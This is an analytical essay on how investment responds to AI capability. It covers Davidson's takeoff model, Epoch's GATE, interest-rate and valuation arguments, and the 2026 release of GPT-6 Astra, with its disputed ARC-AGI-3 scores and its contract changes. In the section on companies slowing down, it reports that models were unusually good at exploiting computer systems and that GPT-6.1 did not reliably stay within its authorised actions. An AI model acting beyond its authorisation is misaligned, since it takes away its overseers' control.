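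An unknown researcher with a strange design would have neither DeepSeek's test scores nor LeCun's reputation, but would have some advantages over Goertzel in 2010. If investors put only 1% of $200 billion a year into unusual approaches, that would pay for 400 teams at the $5 million a year he wanted. Programming may also have become cheaper. Anthropic says Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, but a team with such tools might need fewer than the 33 people in Goertzel's plan.

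The main new disadvantage is that funders will compare a new method with systems that cost billions of dollars to develop, whereas AlexNet only had to beat the work of other small research teams. At an early stage, the new method will almost certainly compare badly, and funders would see a worse version of something they could already rent for a few dollars. They have also heard many more claims about AGI than they had in 2010, so they have more reason to ignore another one. Talented researchers are also more expensive to hire.

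The inventor of a finished system could put it on the internet, let strangers test it and sell its work to companies that already pay for AI. If it did a researcher's job at low cost, customers could find that out within days without understanding the design. Large companies might copy it rather than pay the inventor, but the invention would still be used. A promising design that does not yet work well could therefore still be neglected, but a cheap system that plainly works is much less likely to be.

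### Adoption is slower than funding

Businesses are adopting AI more slowly than investors are funding it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on one Census Bureau survey question. At that pace, the share would take nearly five more years to reach 50%. Meanwhile, capital expenditure at the four large companies is growing by about 75% in one year.

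The Census figure counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, so it understates how much of the economy uses AI. Large companies are further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Among consumers, payment also lags behind use. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users.

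Funding has continued so far despite all this. Investors seem willing to spend on AI for several years while most firms are still working out how to use it, as firms had to with electric power.

### The checklist for ChatGPT and Safe Superintelligence

| | ChatGPT | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 30 November 2022, in public | None before investors paid |
| First money afterwards | A reported $10 billion from Microsoft, announced in January 2023 after talks that began before the release | $1 billion by September 2024, about three months after its founding |
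| First large sum | The same $10 billion; the four big companies' capital expenditure then rose by $96 billion in 2024 | The same $1 billion |
| Did people who could pay see it? | Yes, anybody could try it | They saw only the founders' earlier work |
| Did they believe it? | Yes, though they disagreed about how far it would improve | They trusted the founders |
| Did they know of a use? | Yes, in search, writing and programming | Only in general terms |
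| Could the owner expect to profit? | Uncertain; OpenAI was still making large losses in 2026 | Uncertain, with nothing on sale |
| Could anyone afford the next stage? | Yes | Yes, for the first years of research |
| Did law and owner permit it? | Yes | Yes |
| Length and cause of delay | Under two months for Microsoft's investment; over a year for most capital expenditure, because of construction time and cuts elsewhere | None |

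## Forecasting models of how investment responds to AI capability

Loosemore and Goertzel expected a working AGI to attract money, but they didn't estimate when, how much, or how fast the funding would grow. Forecasters who model AI progress must include these estimates because their results depend on how many chips and researchers are funded each year. Economists have also looked for signs in market prices that investors expect AGI.

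### Davidson's wake-up

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He counted AI as able to automate a task if firms could profitably switch to AI within a year and there were enough chips to replace everyone doing the task.

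His model tracks the "effective compute" in the largest training run, which is the product of three things:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent

In "What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds" (2023), Tom Davidson's best guess was that training an AI that could automate all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that could automate 20% of them. Effective compute is the product of spending on chips, computation per dollar, and the efficiency of algorithms. Investment affects all three, because it pays for research on algorithms and chips as well as for the chips themselves.

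Davidson's computer model assumed that investors underestimate AI at first and then "wake up", which in effect built in Loosemore and Goertzel's main premise. In his best-guess scenario, this happens when AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He estimated that people earn about half of the world's $100 trillion of annual output, so 6% would be worth about $3 trillion a year. In the long version, *Takeoff speeds report*, he wrote that the governments of powerful countries, the leaders of large technology companies, and militaries have to wake up. He thought they would do so by the time AI was producing tens of trillions of dollars a year, and probably much earlier, after impressive demonstrations.

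The wake-up changes how fast spending grows:

| | Before the wake-up | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Research on chips | About 4% a year | 17% a year |
| Research on algorithms | About 20% a year | 25% a year |
| World purchases of chips | 6–18% a year for the whole industry | 22% a year |
| Largest training run | Roughly doubles each year, from $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030 | Grows about 2.6-fold a year, then 22% a year |

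(Most of these are continuous rates. A continuous rate of 22% compounds to about 25% over a year.)

Davidson called such numbers "wild guesses". For chip purchases, he looked at the growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the growth of munitions production in the Second World War. He said he would be surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%.

The fastest growth ends when one training run uses about 10% of the world's computing capacity. Chip purchases can keep growing until they reach 10% of world output, or roughly $10 trillion a year, and spending on chip research stops growing at 1% of world output. In most of his simulations, AGI arrives before chip purchases reach their limit.

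### How much the wake-up matters

Davidson's median result was that AI would take about three years to get from 20% to 100% of tasks. When he varied his assumptions one at a time, the computing needed to train AGI mattered most, followed by the size of the gap between 20% and 100%. Neither the growth of investment nor the 6% threshold was among the seven most important assumptions.

This is partly because his measurement starts at 20%, well after the wake-up, so a later wake-up would mostly delay the start. Investment matters more for the date of AGI. Davidson's median date was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors, a previous forecast by Ajeya Cotra. He attributed about two years of the difference to faster growth in spending on training and about six to early AI systems speeding up research and the economy.

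Investment could also matter a great deal if the gap between 20% automation and full automation is small. If full automation took only 100 times as much effective compute, developers could cross the gap in two or three years, largely by giving one training run a bigger share of existing chips. In 2022 Davidson thought that share could still grow 1,000 to 10,000 times, similar to the overhang Andy Jones described in 2020. Davidson expected ordinary growth in training runs to shrink the remaining room to 10 to 100 times by 2030.

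He pointed out that companies could therefore prevent a very sudden jump in ability by scaling up while AI was still weak. Early spending would also limit how much funding could grow after a later demonstration, because a company already buying all the chips its suppliers can make has little room to expand.

### The model and the spending since

Spending has grown faster than Davidson expected. Growth at a constant annual rate from $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030 would have reached about $45 million in 2024. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) put the cost of that year's leading systems in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Capital expenditure at the four big technology companies is on course to grow by an average of 68% a year from 2023 to 2026, or 46% a year measured from 2022. Davidson's upper limit for growth in chip purchases is 49% a year, equivalent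 to a continuous rate of 40%.

The comparison with capital expenditure is loose, because not all capital expenditure goes on chips, and Davidson forecast the number of chips, deliberately ignoring rising prices. Some of the extra AI chips were also made with factory capacity that would otherwise have made other kinds of chip, so world chip production may have stayed within his range.

The timing of the wake-up is harder to reconcile with the model. At their latest reported rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $110 billion a year, less than 4% of the $3 trillion that corresponds to Davidson's threshold. Investment started to grow quickly when their revenue was far smaller. Investors may have woken up long before AI could do 6% of cognitive work, or AI may already be able to do that much and firms have been slow to use it. It is hard to tell which, because Davidson's threshold depends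 on what AI could do rather than what it does, and he admitted that this would be hard to measure.

Investors also responded at different times. Microsoft raised its capital expenditure sharply in 2023 while Amazon was cutting its own. Davidson acknowledged that he had not modelled anyone's incentives and called his investment assumptions "hacky". His model helps work out the effects of a surge in investment, but it can't show that a demonstration would cause one, because he assumed it would.

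### GATE and the $25 trillion optimum

Epoch AI built the *GATE* model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) to calculate investment instead of assuming it. In the model, more computing and better algorithms let AI do more tasks. This raises economic output, part of which pays for more AI.

Each year, an imaginary "social planner" divides output between consumption, AI and other capital such as buildings and machines. The planner chooses the split that gives a typical household the greatest value of consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much computing it takes to automate each task, so it never has to discover AI's potential, and it invests heavily before AI has produced much of value.

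In the model Epoch AI announced in *GATE* (2025), the planner immediately invests 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, in AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives $25 trillion as the optimal AI investment for 2025, about 60 times what the four big technology companies spent that year on all their capital projects.

Potlogea and Ho explain the figure by how much full automation would be worth. The world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value. As a simplified example, if spending an extra $25 trillion now brought full automation forward from eleven years away to ten, the planner would gain a year of automation worth $50 trillion ten years from now. At a 5% discount rate, that is worth about $31 trillion today, so the planner would spend the money.

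Three assumptions make this prize unusually large and certain:

- enough computing and research will eventually automate any task
- AI can replace people at physical work without anyone having to build robots
- the planner counts every benefit to society, whoever receives it

Potlogea and Ho tested some of these by adding investor uncertainty, in the form of a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, and by assuming that developers miss out on much of the benefit of their research. Together the two changes reduced the model's first-year investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than anyone has spent. They suggest other causes, including fear of regulation or special taxes, reluctance to bet on unknown odds, and conformism, but say they don't know which is most important.

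Epoch AI's researchers conclude from their GATE model that the world may well be investing too little in AI. This is weak evidence, because the same model predicts economic growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The model's optimal investment is dozens of times higher than real investment, most likely because the model leaves out something investors can see. Epoch AI also called the model's default level of investment unrealistic and advised readers to use GATE for general patterns, not exact predictions.

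GATE is even less informative than Davidson's model about whether people would overlook a working AGI, because its planner knows the future and so can't overlook anything. Its optional uncertainty setting is more relevant, since it lets investors revise their beliefs as they see what AI can do. But this setting assumes the point in dispute, that investors would always notice the evidence and understand it.

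### Benefits the owner can't keep

A private owner may invest less than an invention is worth to society, because other people receive part of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new AI method costs $10 billion to develop and is worth $100 billion to society. Competitors copy it and gain $12 billion. Competition pushes prices down, which saves customers $80 billion. The inventor keeps the remaining $8 billion, so it loses $2 billion on the project. A company that foresaw this would not start the project, even though society would gain $90 billion after development costs.

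GATE uses an "R&D wedge" to represent what Epoch AI describes as the difference between the private and social benefits of research. Something like this difference arose with Google's transformer, which OpenAI built on. Potlogea and Ho found that the wedge alone barely changed the model's investment for 2025. This may be because the wedge applies to research, while the model's planner still values chips and data centres at their full benefit to society. A real company gets only what customers pay to use its data centres, so the wedge probably understates the gap between private and social benefits. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub noted that the GATE paper does not treat the planner's choices as a forecast of what a market would do.

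Private companies can also invest too much. If two laboratories race to build nearly the same system, the winner may take most of the customers even though the loser's system would have served them almost as well. The winner's profit is then much larger than the benefit its system added. Google also has a reason to spend money protecting its search business, whether or not its customers gain from that spending. And companies don't bear the full cost of accidents that harm other people. So it's unclear whether the AI industry as a whole is spending too little.

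Benefits that investors can't capture are a greater problem for an unfinished design than for Loosemore and Goertzel's finished machine, because the machine's owner could use it in private and leave competitors less to copy.

### What interest rates suggest

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that if investors expected AGI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be high. They made the argument in an online post that they later turned into an academic paper.

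People who expect AGI to make them far richer have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. People who expect AGI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. Good and bad expectations therefore push interest rates the same way. A standard approximation is:

real interest rate = impatience + (a × expected growth) + yearly chance of extinction

Here *a* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consuming little now and a lot later. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and *a* equal to 1, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 2% a year for 20 years and then 30% a year for the ten years after AGI arrived, average growth over the 30 years would be about 11%, and the 30-year rate would be about 12%. If they expected growth to stay at 2% but saw a 10% chance of extinction each year, the rate would be 13%.

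Actual 30- to 50-year real rates were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either AGI with such large effects was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. The second possibility would count against Loosemore and Goertzel's argument, because investors who miss something that important might also miss an early AGI.

Share prices are a less direct test. In an appendix, Chow and colleagues point out that real interest rates affect the price of every asset, because investors discount future income. AGI might raise both Google's future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, so its share price could rise or fall.

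The most serious reply is that traders have little reason to correct a wrong interest rate. A trader who spots an underpriced share can buy it and get rich, but a reader of Chow and colleagues on LessWrong objected that no trader is paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Someone who believes the end is near can borrow and spend, but one person's borrowing hardly affects the bond market, and nobody can collect winnings after an extinction. The objection considerably weakens the interest-rate argument if AGI would cause a disaster. It is less convincing if AGI would make people rich, because a trader could bet on rising rates and collect as soon as other investors changed their minds, possibly years before AGI arrived.

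Korinek's possible signs that investors expect AGI include rising interest rates, money flowing into AI, and large rises in the share prices of companies that would benefit. He warns that financial markets are noisy and prone to booms and busts. Investment in AI and the valuations of AI companies have since risen enormously. A rise in interest rates would be harder to interpret, because inflation, government borrowing and central banks also affect rates.

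Low interest rates are also compatible with generous funding. The four big technology companies' planned spending for 2026 is well under 1% of world output. Investors could fund all of it because they expect valuable software, without believing the world economy will soon grow by 30% a year.

### What a laboratory's valuation implies

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used companies' market values in a similar argument. If AGI were worth $100 trillion a year and the company that built it kept 10% of that for ten years, the company would collect $100 trillion. A 10% chance of building it would then be worth $10 trillion, before discounting for the wait. No company was worth nearly that much in 2023, so investors apparently did not think any company had such a chance.

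The same sum gives a higher answer now. OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in 2026, and $1.4 trillion divided by $100 trillion implies a 1.4% chance. At the $1.25 trillion it reportedly got, the chance is 1.25%. But small changes in the assumptions produce very different answers:

| Change to the example | Value of success | Chance implied by $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 trillion | 1.4% |
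| Half of the $1.4 trillion is for ordinary products | $100 trillion | 0.7% |
| AGI is worth $50 trillion a year, about what the world now pays workers | $50 trillion | 2.8% |
| The ten years of profit start after a ten-year wait, discounted at 10% a year | $24 trillion | 6% |
| The company keeps 1% instead of 10% | $10 trillion | 14% |
| The company keeps 1%, with the same wait and discount | $2.4 trillion | 59% |

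A valuation of $1.4 trillion could therefore come from an investor who thinks AGI is very unlikely or from one who thinks it is more likely than not.

There are other reasons not to read the result as a forecast. It covers only one laboratory's chance of success, and another laboratory could build AGI instead. Present shareholders may own a much smaller part of the company by the time it builds AGI, because it will probably sell more shares to pay for computing. Valuations leave out any AGI that brings shareholders no profit because it causes a catastrophe or a government takes it over. In a private funding round, the few investors who agree to buy set the price, and they are likely to be optimists. People who think the company is overvalued usually have no way to bet against it.

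Valuations are better evidence of whether investors will fund AGI than of whether it will be achieved. On Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's original numbers, a 1% chance of success would be worth $1 trillion, so investors could fund an attempt without thinking it likely to succeed. In practice, they also need a way to tell a 1% chance from a 0.001% chance, which was Goertzel's difficulty.

### When a human-level system costs more than a person

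Valuations based on AGI assume that it would be cheap enough to use. A system that only matched an ordinary worker and cost more would have little commercial value, as B. V. Bowden argued in 1962. A modern sceptic could add that the world already has billions of human-level minds, many available for a few dollars an hour, and that few people think a shortage of them is the main limit on progress.

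Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count AGI as economically transformative only if it can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, which excludes an expensive superhuman system. They estimate a 16% chance that running costs will fall below that level by 2043, assuming that researchers first find the right algorithms and a fast way to train them.

Other researchers think running costs would be low from the start. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that enough computing for one digital worker would cost about $15,000. The two pairs of researchers disagree mostly about how much computing the human brain does, which both use as a guide to how much AGI would need. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 10^15 calculations per second, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use 10^20 to 10^21. At 10^20, the $15,000 would become $1.5 billion. Both pairs' estimates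 are uncertain because an AI system may need far more or far less computing than a brain does for the same work.

The cost also determines whether investment in digital workers could sustain itself. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's simpler models, economic growth exceeds 30% a year if:

cost per digital worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. At $15,000 per worker, *s* has to be about 20%, an ordinary rate for a rich country. At $50,000 it has to be about 46%, and at $150,000 people would have to invest everything they produced.

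But an expensive AGI might not stay expensive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect hardware to become at most 100 times more cost-efficient in 15 years. At that rate, a system that costs $250 an hour would reach $25 in seven or eight years, and better algorithms could shorten the wait. Investors have waited longer than that for other technologies. Cheaper hardware would not be enough for a system that started out 100,000 times too expensive, so this argument depends on how far the initial cost is from a viable one.

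A company that has trained an AI system could also run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas training a person takes decades and produces one worker. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, training AGI takes so much computing that by the time it is trained, the world could run about ten trillion copies. But copying does not reduce the price of an hour's work. If each copy costs more than the person it replaces, a thousand copies would lose a thousand times as much money as one, unless customers will pay extra for faster work or too few people can do it.

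AI research is a good example of such work. At $250 an hour, a system that worked 2,000 hours a year would cost $500,000. That is far too much for answering letters but possibly less than a laboratory pays a leading researcher. Loosemore and Goertzel's strict kind of AGI would start in that job, where even an expensive system could be worth paying for and could work on reducing its own cost. A household helper that cost as much would probably have to wait for cheaper chips.

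## GPT-6 Astra: money, restraint and the dispute over whether it is AGI

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. The release comes closer to a direct test of Loosemore and Goertzel's prediction than any earlier case, but it is a flawed test because other experts deny that Astra is AGI and because OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, before the public could try the model. OpenAI also stopped some of its own training even though it had plenty of money and a successful system, a possibility Loosemore and Goertzel had not considered.

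### What Astra could do

OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run so far, using more than 100,000 graphics chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra can operate ordinary software by itself. In OpenAI's examples, it laid out a circuit board, drafted a tax return, and formatted a legal contract while booking a tennis court.

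Mathematical results are better evidence than examples a company chooses itself, because other mathematicians can check a proof. For more than a decade, the strongest proven result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that number to 240. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra had helped lower it to 186.

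OpenAI also published test scores for Astra and for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released the same week:

| Test | Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects, with tools) | 57.2% | 65.0% |
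| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 61.2 | 65.7 |

Astra was ahead in mathematics and professional work but behind on the two broadest tests. The figures should be read with some caution. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a *Fortune* reporter compared saved copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed five of the figures after publication.

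### Two scores on one test

The most disputed result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games designed by the ARC Prize Foundation. A program gets no instructions and must work out each game's rules and goal by playing it. People can solve all the games. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, as the foundation reported in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

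The foundation published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two test setups differed mainly in what Astra could remember. For the lower score, it could keep only the notes it chose to write. For the higher score, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and OpenAI's software condensed long conversations. ARC Prize uses the lower-scoring setup to compare models from different companies on equal terms.

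The higher score, 99.9%, does not look like cheating. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general settings available to every customer but not arrangements made specially for the test. OpenAI says its settings were not aimed at ARC-AGI-3. People also remember their own reasoning while they play, so the higher score may be the fairer comparison with a person. ARC Prize, however, thinks a real AGI should manage with notes alone.

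With the fuller memory, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves even after programs could solve the games. But the 62.7% run cost about $26,000, enough to pay ARC Prize's human testers for about 2,000 attempts at a game.

ARC Prize still declined to call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. So even 99.9% under both arrangements would not have been enough. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

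### Who thinks AGI has arrived

Brockman called Astra a "generational leap" and thought people might eventually see it as the arrival of AGI, but he left users to decide. Gary Marcus, who had found GPT-3's mistake about the bathing suit, disputed the claim within days, according to *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, 2026). Yann LeCun's objection to language models in general would rule out Astra too.

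They are partly arguing about different things, as three definitions show:

| Definition of AGI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize: able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently | Astra matches people at small games with fixed rules, which cover few human skills |
| OpenAI: a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Astra leads several tests of professional work, but scores only 41.4% on AutomationBench |
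| Loosemore and Goertzel's strict kind: able to work in an AGI laboratory and improve its own design | OpenAI's agents do some research tasks alone, but people are still central |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its staff use coding agents, provides the evidence on the strict definition. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. A human researcher with that record would need constant help. On the strict definition, the test has therefore not happened yet, but it may not be far off, since both estimated success rates at least doubled in seven months.

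Newer models have not settled the dispute. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 58 points on a revised version of its index, five more than Astra. If Astra is an AGI because of its general ability, Opus 5.5 presumably is one too.

### The missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AGI could be dangerous, predicted this kind of disagreement. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) opens with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75% responded, but only 10% did when two actors in the room pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks the students worried more about looking foolish than about wasting effort.

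A fire alarm removes that worry, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too, so nobody minds getting up to leave. Yudkowsky argued that AGI would have no equivalent, because people could always explain away any sign short of AGI itself.

Yudkowsky thought even leading experts would miss the signs. He gave the example of Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, then flew two years later. Yudkowsky also described a conference panel where most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI surely couldn't do within two years, and after a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that their long forecasts did not come from any real model of progress.

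People also tend to stop calling an ability intelligence once a machine has it. Enthusiasts complain that sceptics keep changing the standard, but Yudkowsky is more sympathetic to the sceptics. Because nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those that people had wrongly thought needed a lot of it. He thinks Deep Blue's victory mostly showed that a machine could play chess without general methods, whereas AlphaGo's methods were general enough to count as some progress towards AGI.

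The same reasoning applies to ARC-AGI-3. Astra's score may mean that it is more general than its predecessors, that the games needed less general intelligence than their designers thought, or some of each. Astra resembles AlphaGo more than Deep Blue because OpenAI built it for general use, though some of the gain may have come from training on similar games. ARC Prize now plans harder tests. It gave its warning beforehand, so it isn't unfairly changing the standard, but people won't agree on whether a system is AGI if a harder test always follows.

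*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, a later explanation of the argument, lists other signs people once proposed, including winning at chess and Go, passing the Turing test and creating art. AI systems have since done all of these, and most people did not conclude that AGI was near. The response to Astra also fits Yudkowsky's prediction. But his argument mostly concerns the period before AGI exists, and a machine that worked for months as a researcher might be much harder to dismiss than a test score.

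### Funding without agreement

Yudkowsky was writing about work on AI safety, and investors face different incentives from the students in the smoke experiment. An investor who acts early may look foolish but may also get rich, and the shares are cheaper while others hesitate.

Investors also don't have to decide whether a system is an AGI if they can see that it is useful. OpenAI's researchers could judge what their coding agents were worth to them without agreeing on a definition. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. However, the researchers didn't actually have to give anything up, and OpenAI can run its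 own models for less than it charges customers.

Beliefs about AGI probably matter more to someone who buys OpenAI's shares at a valuation above $1 trillion, since the price may depend on abilities the company's models don't have yet. But that investor has to judge future profits, and two investors could expect the same profits while disagreeing about whether to call the system that earns them AGI.

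### Contracts that depended on AGI

Microsoft was an exception because its agreement with OpenAI contained an "AGI clause". According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), the clause would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI created an AGI, which the agreement defined as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

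This clause gave the two companies opposite interests in whether a system counted as AGI. If OpenAI reached AGI, it could free itself from Microsoft, which could then lose access to the technology it had paid for. An investor with such a contract might reasonably hesitate to pay for the last stage of development, whereas Loosemore and Goertzel assumed that success would attract money.

OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed on 27 February 2026 that their definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later they dropped both, as the programmer Willison (2026) noticed. In *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, OpenAI said it would pay Microsoft a capped share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses Microsoft's business, concluded that the payments no longer depended on AGI. A person familiar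 with Microsoft's position told the press that the company had given up its exclusive rights "in return for certainty".

Microsoft evidently preferred dates and percentages to an argument about what counts as AGI. The change also made Brockman's September remark much less important, because the remark no longer threatened OpenAI's largest shareholder.

Similar but less well-founded reports appeared about a second contract. In February 2026 Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion and paid $15 billion of it immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI* repeated a report that the other $35 billion might depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an "AGI milestone". GeekWire's *Filings*, which covers Amazon's disclosures, confirms that a public offering would oblige Amazon to buy the rest of the shares it had committed to, an obligation that would expire at the end of 2028.

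The alternative condition was a milestone, but Amazon blacked out its definition in the public copy. Mentat's *Amazon OpenAI $35B AGI deal* argues that reporters guessed it was AGI. It also quotes Sam Altman's denial: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." This doesn't quite address the reporters' claim, which was that AGI would trigger a payment, not stop one.

*Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Amazon had paid the whole $35 billion by about the end of July, when OpenAI had still not gone public. Amazon paid in two parts and did not name the milestones. If the milestone was AGI, the two companies must have privately agreed, at least a month before Astra's release, that OpenAI had reached it. An ordinary commercial or technical target is much more likely.

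### The money before and after Astra

Investors paid for most of Astra before they could see it. OpenAI's funding in early 2026 included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. By September the company already had the chips, staff and customers that Loosemore and Goertzel expected a demonstration to bring.

In late September OpenAI began a funding round that it later scaled back. It first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, though other reports give $1.4 trillion. By 6 November, nine weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI had received $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation from investors including the fund managers Coatue and T. Rowe Price. Six days later the total had reached $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion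 Valuation* (2026), citing CNBC.

After its most impressive demonstration, OpenAI raised only about an eighth as much money as it had in March, although its valuation was 47% higher. This fits poorly with a simple version of Loosemore and Goertzel's argument, in which a better demonstration brings more money. However, a company that has just raised so much needs less, and the additional abilities may have surprised investors very little.

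OpenAI's revenue that autumn can't show how much Astra added either, because the reported figures differ too much.

### The companies slow down

OpenAI held back its own work several times in 2026. After a serious security incident involving its agents in July, it imposed a two-week pause on the trial-and-error training that prepares models for release, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also delayed Astra to add safety tests, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.

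OpenAI went further in late September, after more incidents, and paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

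OpenAI also recorded 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because it hired people and partly because existing researchers switched to that work. This kind of restraint redirects expert labour but does not necessarily reduce it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed with Amodei and made the same commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security.

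Some employees went further than their employers. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned that September and warned that AI could kill everyone. In October, current and recently departed employees of AI companies testified to New York's city council about the risks.

The US government chose not to force a slowdown. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The agreement is voluntary and unenforceable in court. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026) records his position that week. Trump's refusal to slow the companies fits Loosemore and Goertzel's expectation of rivalry between states, but a voluntary agreement is much less than a national project like Apollo.

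### Why pausing is harder than paying

Restraint requires more agreement than investment does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each have a 60% chance of independently concluding that a new kind of AI is extremely powerful. If every company that reaches this conclusion invests heavily, the chance that at least one does so is about 99%. If every company that reaches it stops instead, the chance that all five stop is only about 8%. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a single company can still start a race or keep one going.

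The lack of a fire alarm for AGI, which Yudkowsky described, therefore matters more for restraint than for funding. An investor can profit from being nearly alone in noticing an AGI, but a company that pauses loses ground to its rivals unless they also see the danger and know that everyone else does.

OpenAI and Anthropic had trouble agreeing even on something much smaller than a pause. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they negotiated an arrangement to test each other's models and drew up contracts, but then let it lapse. Ehsan thinks the failure shows a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape, but one lapsed deal is not enough to show that. OpenAI did pause without an agreement, though it alone decided when to end its pauses.

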